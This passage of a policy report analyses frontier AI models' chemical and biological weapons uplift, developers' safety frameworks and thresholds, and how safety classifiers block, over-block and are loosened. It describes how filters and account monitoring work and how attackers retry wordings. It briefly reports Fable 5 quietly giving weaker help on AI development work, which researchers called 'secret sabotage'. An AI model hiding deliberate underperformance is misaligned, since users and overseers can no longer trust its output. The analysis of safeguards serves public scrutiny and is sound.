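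It is harder to say how far these results apply to a real attacker. The participants' work was easier in some ways, because they had a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks of four-hour sessions and could not study at home, whereas Aum Shinrikyo spent years on its weapons. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design.

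The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the trial, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 more than nine months after it ended. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### What developers found for their 2026 models

In February 2026 Anthropic did not think that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could help well-resourced groups produce new kinds of chemical or biological weapon (*Risk Report*, 2026). By June it had concluded that without safeguards Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In August it claimed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else.

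The most striking evidence for these statements came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored every specialist pair. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

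All six pairs had Mythos 5, so the exercise compared generalists with specialists and had no group without the model. The sample was also very small, and the time saved is the graders' estimate. Even so, the result fits the worry that a competent biologist with a strong model may no longer need the rare specialist whom a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit.

In another exercise, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Biological defence specialists who probed the model separately said that it made expert research faster and broader. They also found that it invented citations and data, produced overoptimistic plans and continued with requests after detecting a scientific flaw in them. A beginner might build on these faults, many of which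 an expert would notice.

This is compatible with the laboratory trial, because Hong and colleagues studied beginners using 2025 models, while Anthropic is concerned about trained, well-funded teams using a much newer one. But the evidence supports the June statement better than the August one. The system card describes no trial comparing the model with rival companies' models, and the one comparison group it mentions had only the internet. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its pre-release tests would work.

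Judging by the tests, the model probably saves trained teams a good deal of time and lets them work outside their own specialities. That would be a reasonable concern even if a competitor's model could do much the same.

Any lead Fable 5 had did not last long, even within Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports chemical and biological test results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1. The company gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable. It treats both models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but not as able to replace the scarce experts needed to make a novel one.

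MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the risk judgement on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to work with third parties to develop new tests for novel weapons, run larger human trials and have independent assessors judge the risk.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it applied its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution, stating in *ChatGPT agent* that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* places three newer models in the same "High" category for biological and chemical risk as ChatGPT agent. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the strongest of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, before release, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes limits in the model's judgement and perspective. Anthropic's testers had found similar limits in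 Mythos 5.

### AI-designed viruses and RNA

Designs are easier to check than advice because someone can build them and see whether they work. In September 2025, King and colleagues at Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute published *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used AI models trained on DNA sequences to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

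An AI model can therefore compose an entire working genome, at least a very small one. This does not show that anyone could do the same with a virus that infects people. King and colleagues started from one of the best-studied bacteriophages and kept viruses of humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. About 19 in 20 designs failed, so anyone repeating the work would need the skill and equipment to build and test hundreds. The models were specialised biological design tools used by experts.

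General-purpose models have since begun to do design work too. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic tested its design skills against those of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished data on RNA sequences, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of the group at predicting how well sequences would perform, and above the 75th at designing new ones. One of its eight attempts beat the best human design.

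These results can be consistent with the specialists' complaint that Mythos 5 was weak at coming up with new ideas, because the RNA task gave the model data and a score to maximise. The specialists wanted it to decide what was worth trying, and it mostly recombined published work. A weapons programme would need both abilities, though its own scientists could decide what to try.

### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry than on biology. Chemistry appears to have no counterpart to the Virology Capabilities Test in public debate, and no laboratory trial as large as the one by Hong and colleagues. This gap is a problem for the case for restrictions, because Danzig's account of Aum implies that written advice matters more in chemistry than in biology.

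The most often cited study, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022), is about a different sort of AI. It describes an experiment with MegaSyn, a program that the researchers' small American drug company used to propose new medicines. MegaSyn normally avoided toxic molecules. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers made it favour them instead, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the program predicted to be even more toxic.

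Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity predictions may be wrong, and it is unknown whether a chemist could make the molecules, keep them stable or spread them. The experiment is good evidence that the same software can be used for medicine and for harm, but weak evidence of uplift, because the users were professional drug designers using their own program.

The main public evidence on frontier models is a ten-person trial that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5. Seven chemists with doctorates could use the model and three had only the internet. They worked separately on a task about novel chemical agents, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group. It describes that group as non-expert, presumably because these chemists were not weapons specialists. The help was mostly moderate.

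A trial this small could still be persuasive if all three internet-only chemists scored below everyone in the other group, which would happen by chance only once in 120 trials. But the system card gives no individual grades or margin of error, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two groups' scores overlapped.

In separate testing, chemical weapons experts rated Mythos 5's help at or near specialist level, higher than the typical rating in biology. They listed faults that would be serious in a laboratory, including arithmetic errors, incorrect notation for molecules and invented quantities presented as confidently as real ones. The attack plans from the ten-person trial looked plausible on paper, but they faced problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve, and only trained chemists could have carried out its instructions for larger quantities.

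## How a test result becomes a decision to restrict

Companies use safety frameworks to decide whether a model's score on a virology test is reason to restrict public access to its answers. In these documents, a developer sets out in advance which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do once a model has them.

The process starts with naming the ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that an ability must meet for the company to track it closely. The ability could plausibly lead to harm, and OpenAI can measure it. The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm was not possible at that scale, or for that kind of attacker, with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm happens at once or cannot be stopped once it has begun. Biological and chemical weapons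 meet all five conditions. The illicit drug trade kills enough people but would probably fail the last two, since it was thriving before 2021 and does its damage gradually. That may be why OpenAI has no threshold for drugs.

The company then sets a threshold and tests new models against it. OpenAI runs automated tests on each model and checks the results with slower methods, such as probing by experts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also provides for lower "alert thresholds", meant to warn the company that a model may cross the actual threshold before the next full assessment.

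People then judge the results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a response, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If a company finds that a model has crossed the threshold, or might have, it adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

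### The thresholds in 2026

Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons, and OpenAI's High and Critical levels are divided in much the same way. Google DeepMind separates its levels by how much harm could result. "ASL-3" in the table stands for AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's name for a package of safeguards against persistent misuse and model theft.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company then does |
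|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Applies ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons | Extends safeguards at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advises policymakers |
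| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Puts strong safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | "Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
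| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of "significant but not severe harm" | Takes measures in proportion to the risk |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Help the same people enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Also writes a safety case before release |

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a safety case as a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

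Anthropic has described its higher threshold in the most detail. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. With the model's help, the team could go from designing an agent to releasing it without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The result could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse.

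The other definitions are less precise. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team notes that Google does not explain how severe harm differs from significant harm, although that is the only difference between its two levels.

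All three companies use old baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind with having no generative AI at all. A model can therefore cross a threshold without adding anything to what rival models already offer. Old baselines are useful because if every company compared its model with its rivals' latest, each could point to the others and none would ever have to restrict anything. Google DeepMind takes rivals' models into account later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

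Decisions about chemistry mostly follow those about biology. OpenAI uses its biology tests as the indicator for both fields because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, so a model can be rated High for chemistry with little evidence about chemistry. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was prioritizing pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It reasoned that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to do catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to catch them.

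### The first two activations

Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to make the case that a new model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, the stronger safeguards applied. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explicitly extends those safeguards to models for which crossing the threshold "has not been ruled out".

Claude Opus 4 became the first such model in May 2025. In Anthropic's trial of bioweapon planning, plans written with the model scored 63 percent and plans written with only the internet scored 25 percent. The ratio of about 2.5 was below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8, and every participant still made critical errors.

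That wasn't reassuring because Anthropic gave a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the score for Opus 4 could plausibly have been 76 percent, just over three times the internet group's. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic assessed at the same time, scored 42 percent with a margin of 11 points. Even the top of that range is only 2.1 times the internet group's score. (Both ratios ignore the uncertainty in the internet group's score, which would widen the ranges.) Deloitte's specialists, who also questioned the models for Anthropic, found substantially more risk from Opus 4 at some stages of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

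OpenAI reached its first High rating in biology in a similar way. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* described the safeguards the company was building. OpenAI then treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence of danger. It could still release the model because it thought it could catch misuse in time. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI had concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, which gave it a pattern to look for.

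OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now describes a general practice of treating models as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence that they have.

### Ruling danger out and proving it

The two standards can lead to opposite decisions from the same data. Suppose a company had only the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues to go on. The trial's pooled results for all five tasks are consistent with models making beginners anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The company would release its model without restrictions if it required proof of danger, but would restrict it if it had to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

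Requiring proof of danger before restricting a model is difficult because nobody can run the decisive experiment. Anthropic has to test its models on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and it acknowledges that good results on these are hard to translate into how much a model would help a real attacker over several months. Proof might come only with an attack. A company can also loosen a filter that is too strict, as Anthropic did with its biology filter in August 2026, two months after the release of Fable 5, but it can't undo an epidemic caused by restricting too little.

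A developer that restricts a model whenever it "cannot rule out" dangerous capability may never be able to clear a capable one. OpenAI acknowledges that some tests can help show a model is below a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that the model has crossed it. The newest models score high on nearly every test, so their results usually leave the question open. After Opus 4, Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for every model of similar or greater general ability, and reserved its costly planning trials for weaker models that might not need them. It is hard to see what result would now lead Anthropic to lift those safeguards from a frontier model. Nine months after the decision on Opus 4, it still reported "significant uncertainty" about how much risk the model posed.

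Precaution has since looked justified in cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. By September, OpenAI (2026) was calling Astra its first model to reach that level. Such quick confirmation is unlikely in biology, because testers cannot let a model make a weapon the way they can let it attack a practice network.

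The Astra case also shows that a model rated Critical can still be released. OpenAI tightened its security, paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and then released the model widely.

### The higher threshold

The open question for Anthropic in 2026 has been whether its models have crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

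Anthropic's own record gives that doubt some support. Its first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between the models it had tested and the danger point. In October 2024 it dropped the figure because the science of testing was not mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. Anthropic said at the time that the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). That reasoning would not hold if abilities jumped suddenly. Between February and June 2026, Anthropic also reversed its judgement of whether its best model could help well-resourced groups.

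The June judgement is compatible with staying below the higher threshold, because a model can help a team a great deal and still be unable to replace the specialist. But the broad biology filters on Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 closely resemble what the policy prescribes for models above that threshold, even though Anthropic says neither model is above it. The company appears to have adopted the response early, so scientists who run into these filters are dealing with a decision Anthropic chose to make and its written rule did not require.

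### The decision in numbers

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was not feasible to confidently quantify the chance of a catastrophe by this route or how much damage to expect. Any decision to restrict still implies a view on both, and an example with invented numbers can show which of them matters most.

The inequality in the first section used Δp for the amount by which a restriction lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe. That amount is the product of two others. Let a be the yearly chance of an attack that the unrestricted model would add, and s the share of this added risk that the restriction removes. With H for the harm and L for the yearly cost in lost research, the restriction is worth having if

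a × H × s > L.

Suppose that a is one in 10,000, H is $10 trillion, s is 30 percent and L is $200 million. The restriction then prevents $300 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs. Only H has any empirical basis, since Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 had cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. Each later row of the table changes only one of these inputs.

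| Input changed | New value | Harm prevented per year | Research lost per year | Restrict? | Answer flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $300 million | $200 million | Yes | – |
| Added chance of attack (a) | 1 in 100,000 | $30 million | $200 million | No | 1 in 15,000 |
| Harm (H) | $1 trillion | $30 million | $200 million | No | $6.7 trillion |
| Share of risk removed (s) | 10% | $100 million | $200 million | No | 20% |
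| Lost research (L) | $400 million | $300 million | $400 million | No | $300 million |

Any of the four quantities can change whether the restriction is worthwhile, but *a* matters most because informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. If *a* is one in 1,000, the restriction is worthwhile even if it removes only a tenth of the added risk. If *a* is one in 100,000, even a perfect restriction would prevent only $100 million of harm a year, which is less than it would cost.

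For chemistry, by contrast, if an attack did $10 billion of damage and the other inputs stayed the same, the model would have to add nearly 7 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack before the restriction paid for itself. Restricting chemistry would be easier to justify if it held back much less research than restricting biology, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of either effect.

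The same arithmetic applies when a company has no proof that its model is dangerous. Suppose a is one in 1,000 if the model is dangerous and zero if it isn't. A company that puts the chance of danger at 10 percent should use an average of one in 10,000, the figure in the example, and restrict without waiting for proof. If it puts the chance below about one in 15, it should not restrict, even though it still cannot rule the danger out. A company that cannot rule out a risk therefore has a reason to estimate how likely it is. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from these weapons, but its published tiers contain no probabilities.

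### Companies as their own judges

The developer sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and earns money from the release. It can also change the rules. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

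In late May, shortly before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. At least part of the change seems to have made the threshold stricter, since in February the company had described the threat as damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and the current threshold includes damage comparable to it. Even so, outsiders have to place a good deal of trust in a company that changes its definition of danger just before a major release.

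Outsiders have limited means of checking this process. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the model it covers has crossed a separate threshold, for automating AI research, and the public version omits important information. A worrying result in biology does not trigger a review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for one at any time. The GovAI team member who examined Google DeepMind's framework found that it did not specify who could block a release or what would happen if internal teams disagreed.

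The companies can reply that they know their models best and have shown they will act against their commercial interest. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted costly safeguards although the evidence did not prove that their models were dangerous. Anthropic also shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations of the policy anonymously, and it sometimes lets outsiders examine a judgement about biology, as in MCNAIR's review of Mythos 5.1.

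This is a fair answer to the charge that the companies ignore risk, but it is less convincing as evidence that they judge the risk accurately, because a company can be too cautious as well as too lax. The lost research in the inequality mostly harms scientists and patients, and an attack would mostly harm the public. The company bears only part of either harm, so its own interests are a poor guide to weighing them. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Members of the US Congress have proposed bills that would set up outside evaluation.

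## How answers are blocked for the general public

A company that restricts a subject has to apply the restriction to millions of requests, nearly all from people with no interest in weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI do this mainly with safety classifiers.

### From request to answer

When a student asks Claude Fable why some viruses infect only certain animals, a classifier checks the question along with everything else the model reads, including attached files, stored memories and web search results. A user can therefore trigger a block without typing anything suspicious, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The checks continue while Fable writes its answer, so a block can also cut the answer off partway through.

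If the classifier flags something, the result depends on how the user reached the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically fall back to Claude Opus 5 and show a notice naming the model that answered. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger the same block because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Companies that build Fable into their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

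Opus has its own filters, so it may refuse the request too. Anthropic said at launch that Fable also has the narrower weapons filter that the company puts on all its recent frontier models. The broad biology filter also covers questions that are probably innocent but that Anthropic does not want its strongest public model to answer.

### Rules, training and the safety margin

Anthropic defines what the classifier should block in a set of written rules it calls a constitution. (This is separate from the better-known constitution that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.) In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote these rules, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it.

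The training data for such a classifier typically consist of sample requests and answers, each labeled as allowed or prohibited under the rules. The classifier learns from these samples to sort requests that are not among them. The samples near the boundary between allowed and prohibited matter most. For example, if the rules allow questions about how vaccines work, the training data need to include many ordinary vaccine questions and some that start the same way but ask for prohibited information.

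A classifier usually produces a score, roughly the chance that a request belongs to the restricted category, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × B.

When p is small, this is nearly the same as p > B/M. If answering a harmful request is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, even though almost all requests just above that threshold are harmless.

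Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the idea for the company's cybersecurity filters, which only let through requests that look very clearly safe. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an input that barely gets past the filter is likely to reach something harmless.

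The sizes of B and M are both debatable. A fallback makes B smaller, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model, so a developer that offers one can set a wider margin. M is much smaller than the harm of an epidemic, because a single answer is very unlikely to cause one. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it worries less about one response that slips through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help. That is a reason for a narrower margin, as long as the developer can detect someone who keeps trying.

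### Fable 5 from June to August

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. It suspected that the underlying model could already replace world-class experts in a few areas, and it chose a broad block over a more precise one so that it could release the model sooner. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that restricted requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest ones.

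A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured how often Fable 5's filters blocked ordinary questions. It gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam for AI models, 15 in each of eight subjects. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's filters blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
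| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to recover a store of energy after hard exercise.

The write-up emphasises that Fable blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, that difference could easily be chance. The results show that the filter treated school biology and virology much the same, which fits Anthropic's account. The write-up calls the pattern a "mis-fire", but Anthropic had meant to block nearly everything in biology and expected users to find it frustrating.

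Users complained about the over-blocking, and it became a running joke. Some reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted the remark the day after the release.

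Two days later, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline because of the US government's order on foreign nationals. It restored the model on 1 July, switched on the revised biology filter on 6 August, and announced the filter the next day. The public used Fable 5 with the original filter for about five and a half weeks in total.

The revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing and let Fable give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic's current help page also lists drug design. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September, and the help page lists the same restrictions for Fable 5.2.

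If the first filter blocked almost all biology requests, an 85 percent cut would leave up to about 15 percent of them still going to Opus. This estimate is rough because Anthropic did not describe the mix of requests in its test, but it suggests that the new filter was still broad.

The announcement gave no matching figure for harmful requests that the filter misses. Anthropic said only that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the filter became more accurate or just more lenient. Rewriting the rules and retraining on them could well have made it more accurate, but a developer can also reduce false positives by raising the score at which blocking starts, which lets more harmful requests through.

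A miss rate would also cover only the traffic that passes through the filter. Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on conversations with its contractors for about eleven months up to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported from the company's own risk report. The contractors were not members of the public, but the lapse shows that a good classifier can fail because nobody has connected it to the traffic it is meant to screen.

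### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people if harmful requests are rare enough. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose the public sends 10 million biology requests, of which 10 are harmful. A filter that catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest would block about 10 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one block in 10,000 would stop a harmful request, despite the low error rate, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by a million to one.

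In the second row of the table, false positives fall by 85 percent and nothing else changes. In the third, they fall by the same amount, but the looser filter is assumed to catch only 90 percent of harmful requests.

| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless blocks for each harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 9.9 | 0.1 | About 10,100 |
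| 85% fewer false positives | 15,000 | 9.9 | 0.1 | About 1,500 |
| 85% fewer false positives, 90% caught | 15,000 | 9.0 | 1.0 | About 1,700 |

The cut is a large improvement because it spares 85,000 people a needless block. But the third filter misses ten times as many harmful requests as the second, and users would see almost no difference between them. The missing figure matters because a company could truthfully announce "85 percent fewer fallbacks" with either filter.

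A block is therefore very weak evidence against the person who triggers it. In the second row, someone whose request is blocked is still about 1,500 times more likely to be innocent than not. If a developer banned people after a single block, almost everyone it banned would be an honest user.

Further training could reduce the 15,000, but only up to a point. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless requests come from professional researchers and read exactly like the 10 harmful ones. A filter that catches 99 percent of the harmful requests must also block about 99 percent of the researchers' requests, or 9,900 of them. If the developer loosens the filter until half the researchers' requests get through, about half the harmful ones will too.

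When honest and dishonest requests look alike, more examples or clearer rules cannot help a classifier separate them, because the text contains nothing that distinguishes them. Only information from outside the conversation can do that, and trusted access is meant to supply it. Real requests are probably not quite this uniform, and a long conversation may reveal more than one question does.

### OpenAI's and Google's filters

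OpenAI restricts similar subjects differently, checking every GPT-6 Astra conversation in two stages. A fast classifier looks for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes anything it flags to a slower reasoning model. The second model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. The first stage can safely flag a harmless question, such as one about giraffes, because a flag only triggers the second check. Fable's launch filter behaved much like the first stage would if its flags blocked answers directly.

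OpenAI also trains Astra itself to refuse dangerous requests. It keeps this training separate from that of the classifiers so that both are less likely to miss the same thing. For higher-risk uses, it also monitors patterns of activity inside the model. If these suggest that a harmful passage is coming, the system pauses the text and runs another check on it.

OpenAI's examples of what it withholds from the public are all practical laboratory help: troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. Anthropic lists whole subjects, such as toxicology. As written, OpenAI's restriction is therefore narrower, and a scientist with a theoretical question may get more help from Astra than from Fable. But when OpenAI's system blocks an answer, the user doesn't get one from a weaker model instead, at least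 in the process the system card describes.

OpenAI also published results from SecureBio, an outside group that measured both kinds of error in Astra with its safeguards on and had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol, so misses fell by about half. It wrongly refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. OpenAI made its filters stricter within a month of Anthropic loosening its own, and each change reduced one kind of error but increased, or may have increased, the other.

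These percentages are not a reliable guide to everyday traffic, because a test like this probably includes many requests chosen because they are borderline. Every answer to a forbidden request also counts as a miss, although SecureBio had noted in its work on Sol that such answers vary a good deal in risk.

With 17.1 percent of harmful requests getting through, an attacker who needed five separate answers would get all five on the first try only about once in 7,000 attempts, if each request's chance were independent. The real protection must be weaker, because attackers can try again and a wording that works once will probably work on the next question too.

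OpenAI monitors accounts as well as single requests, to recover some of the information that a single request lacks. An account that repeatedly seeks prohibited practical help can get closer review, stricter refusals, or a ban. This works best against an attacker who keeps using the same account.

Google's public descriptions are much more general. Google (2026) writes that it adds safety filters and conditional instructions outside the model, in addition to training the model itself. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches a danger threshold. ConductAtlas's summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro documentation confirms that the chemical and biological safeguards stayed active in that model. These descriptions don't specify which biology questions Google's filters block or how often the filters are wrong, so Google can't be fairly compared with the other two companies.

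### What false positives cost, and who pays

The mildest consequence is a somewhat worse answer. Opus 5 is good enough for most people who ask Fable about biology, and the notice tells them that a weaker model answered, so a scientist can check the result or look elsewhere. At launch, Fable also gave weaker help with some work on developing AI models, but without telling users, and researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Goldman reported that the company apologised and made that restriction visible.

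Blocks are more disruptive when software uses the model unsupervised. In the test with the 120 exam questions, Fable's blocks came back as errors, and according to the write-up, a single error could halt a larger job involving several AI agents. Companies can avoid some of this by configuring a fallback, if they know they need one. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to discourage people from probing its filters in bulk. It doesn't charge for similar blocks in cybersecurity.

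Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. That may be true, but Anthropic counts a false positive only when the filter blocks something outside its intended scope. Professional virology is inside that scope, so an honest researcher's blocked requests may not count as false positives, however many there are.

Independent testers also had trouble telling which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log and not in the answer, so a tester who missed the log could credit Fable with answers that Opus had written. This makes it harder for outsiders to measure the abilities that Anthropic gives as its reason for the filter.

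For working scientists, the main problem is that they cannot rely on the model at all. Anthropic recommends against using Fable for professional biology or drug development. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the restrictions in a post that Goldman quoted: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." But most of the criticism in Goldman's article was about the limits on AI development, and there are few public accounts of biology projects that the filter delayed. The complaints are evidence that the filter annoyed people, but they don't measure how much research was lost.

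That loss may be growing. Over the summer, Anthropic moved the biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which gave the public a better substitute. It has since released Opus 5.5, but restricted biology questions still go to Opus 5, presumably because Opus 5.5 has the same broad biology filters as Fable. Unless Anthropic changes this, the public will keep getting answers from Opus 5 while vetted researchers get better models.

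Anthropic's reply to its critics is that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Goldman that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first but wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could.

This is a convincing defence of the launch. Programmers got the model weeks earlier, and biologists could use it for everything except biology instead of waiting for all of it. Opus answered students' blocked biology homework questions for a few weeks, which seems a minor drawback. A critic might say Anthropic could have prevented this by doing the August revision first, since it took only several weeks of rewriting rules and retraining, but that is the delay Anthropic was trying to avoid.

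Fable 5.2, released in November, five months after the first launch, still diverts a large fraction of questions in virology, toxicology and drug design. The reply does not cover these blocks, because they are intentional and more time to tune the classifier would not remove them. Anthropic has to defend them by how dangerous the answers are and how well it can identify the researchers who should get those answers anyway.

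## How researchers are verified for fuller access

Scientists whose work triggers the public filters can ask OpenAI or Anthropic for fuller access. For example, a university group might study snake venom in the hope of finding a blood pressure medicine, as the developers of captopril did. Fable would send many of the group's questions to Opus 5, and OpenAI's models might refuse to help it improve a method for modifying a toxin. To get those answers, the group would have to tell OpenAI or Anthropic who it is, where it works and what it is trying to do.

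### Where to apply

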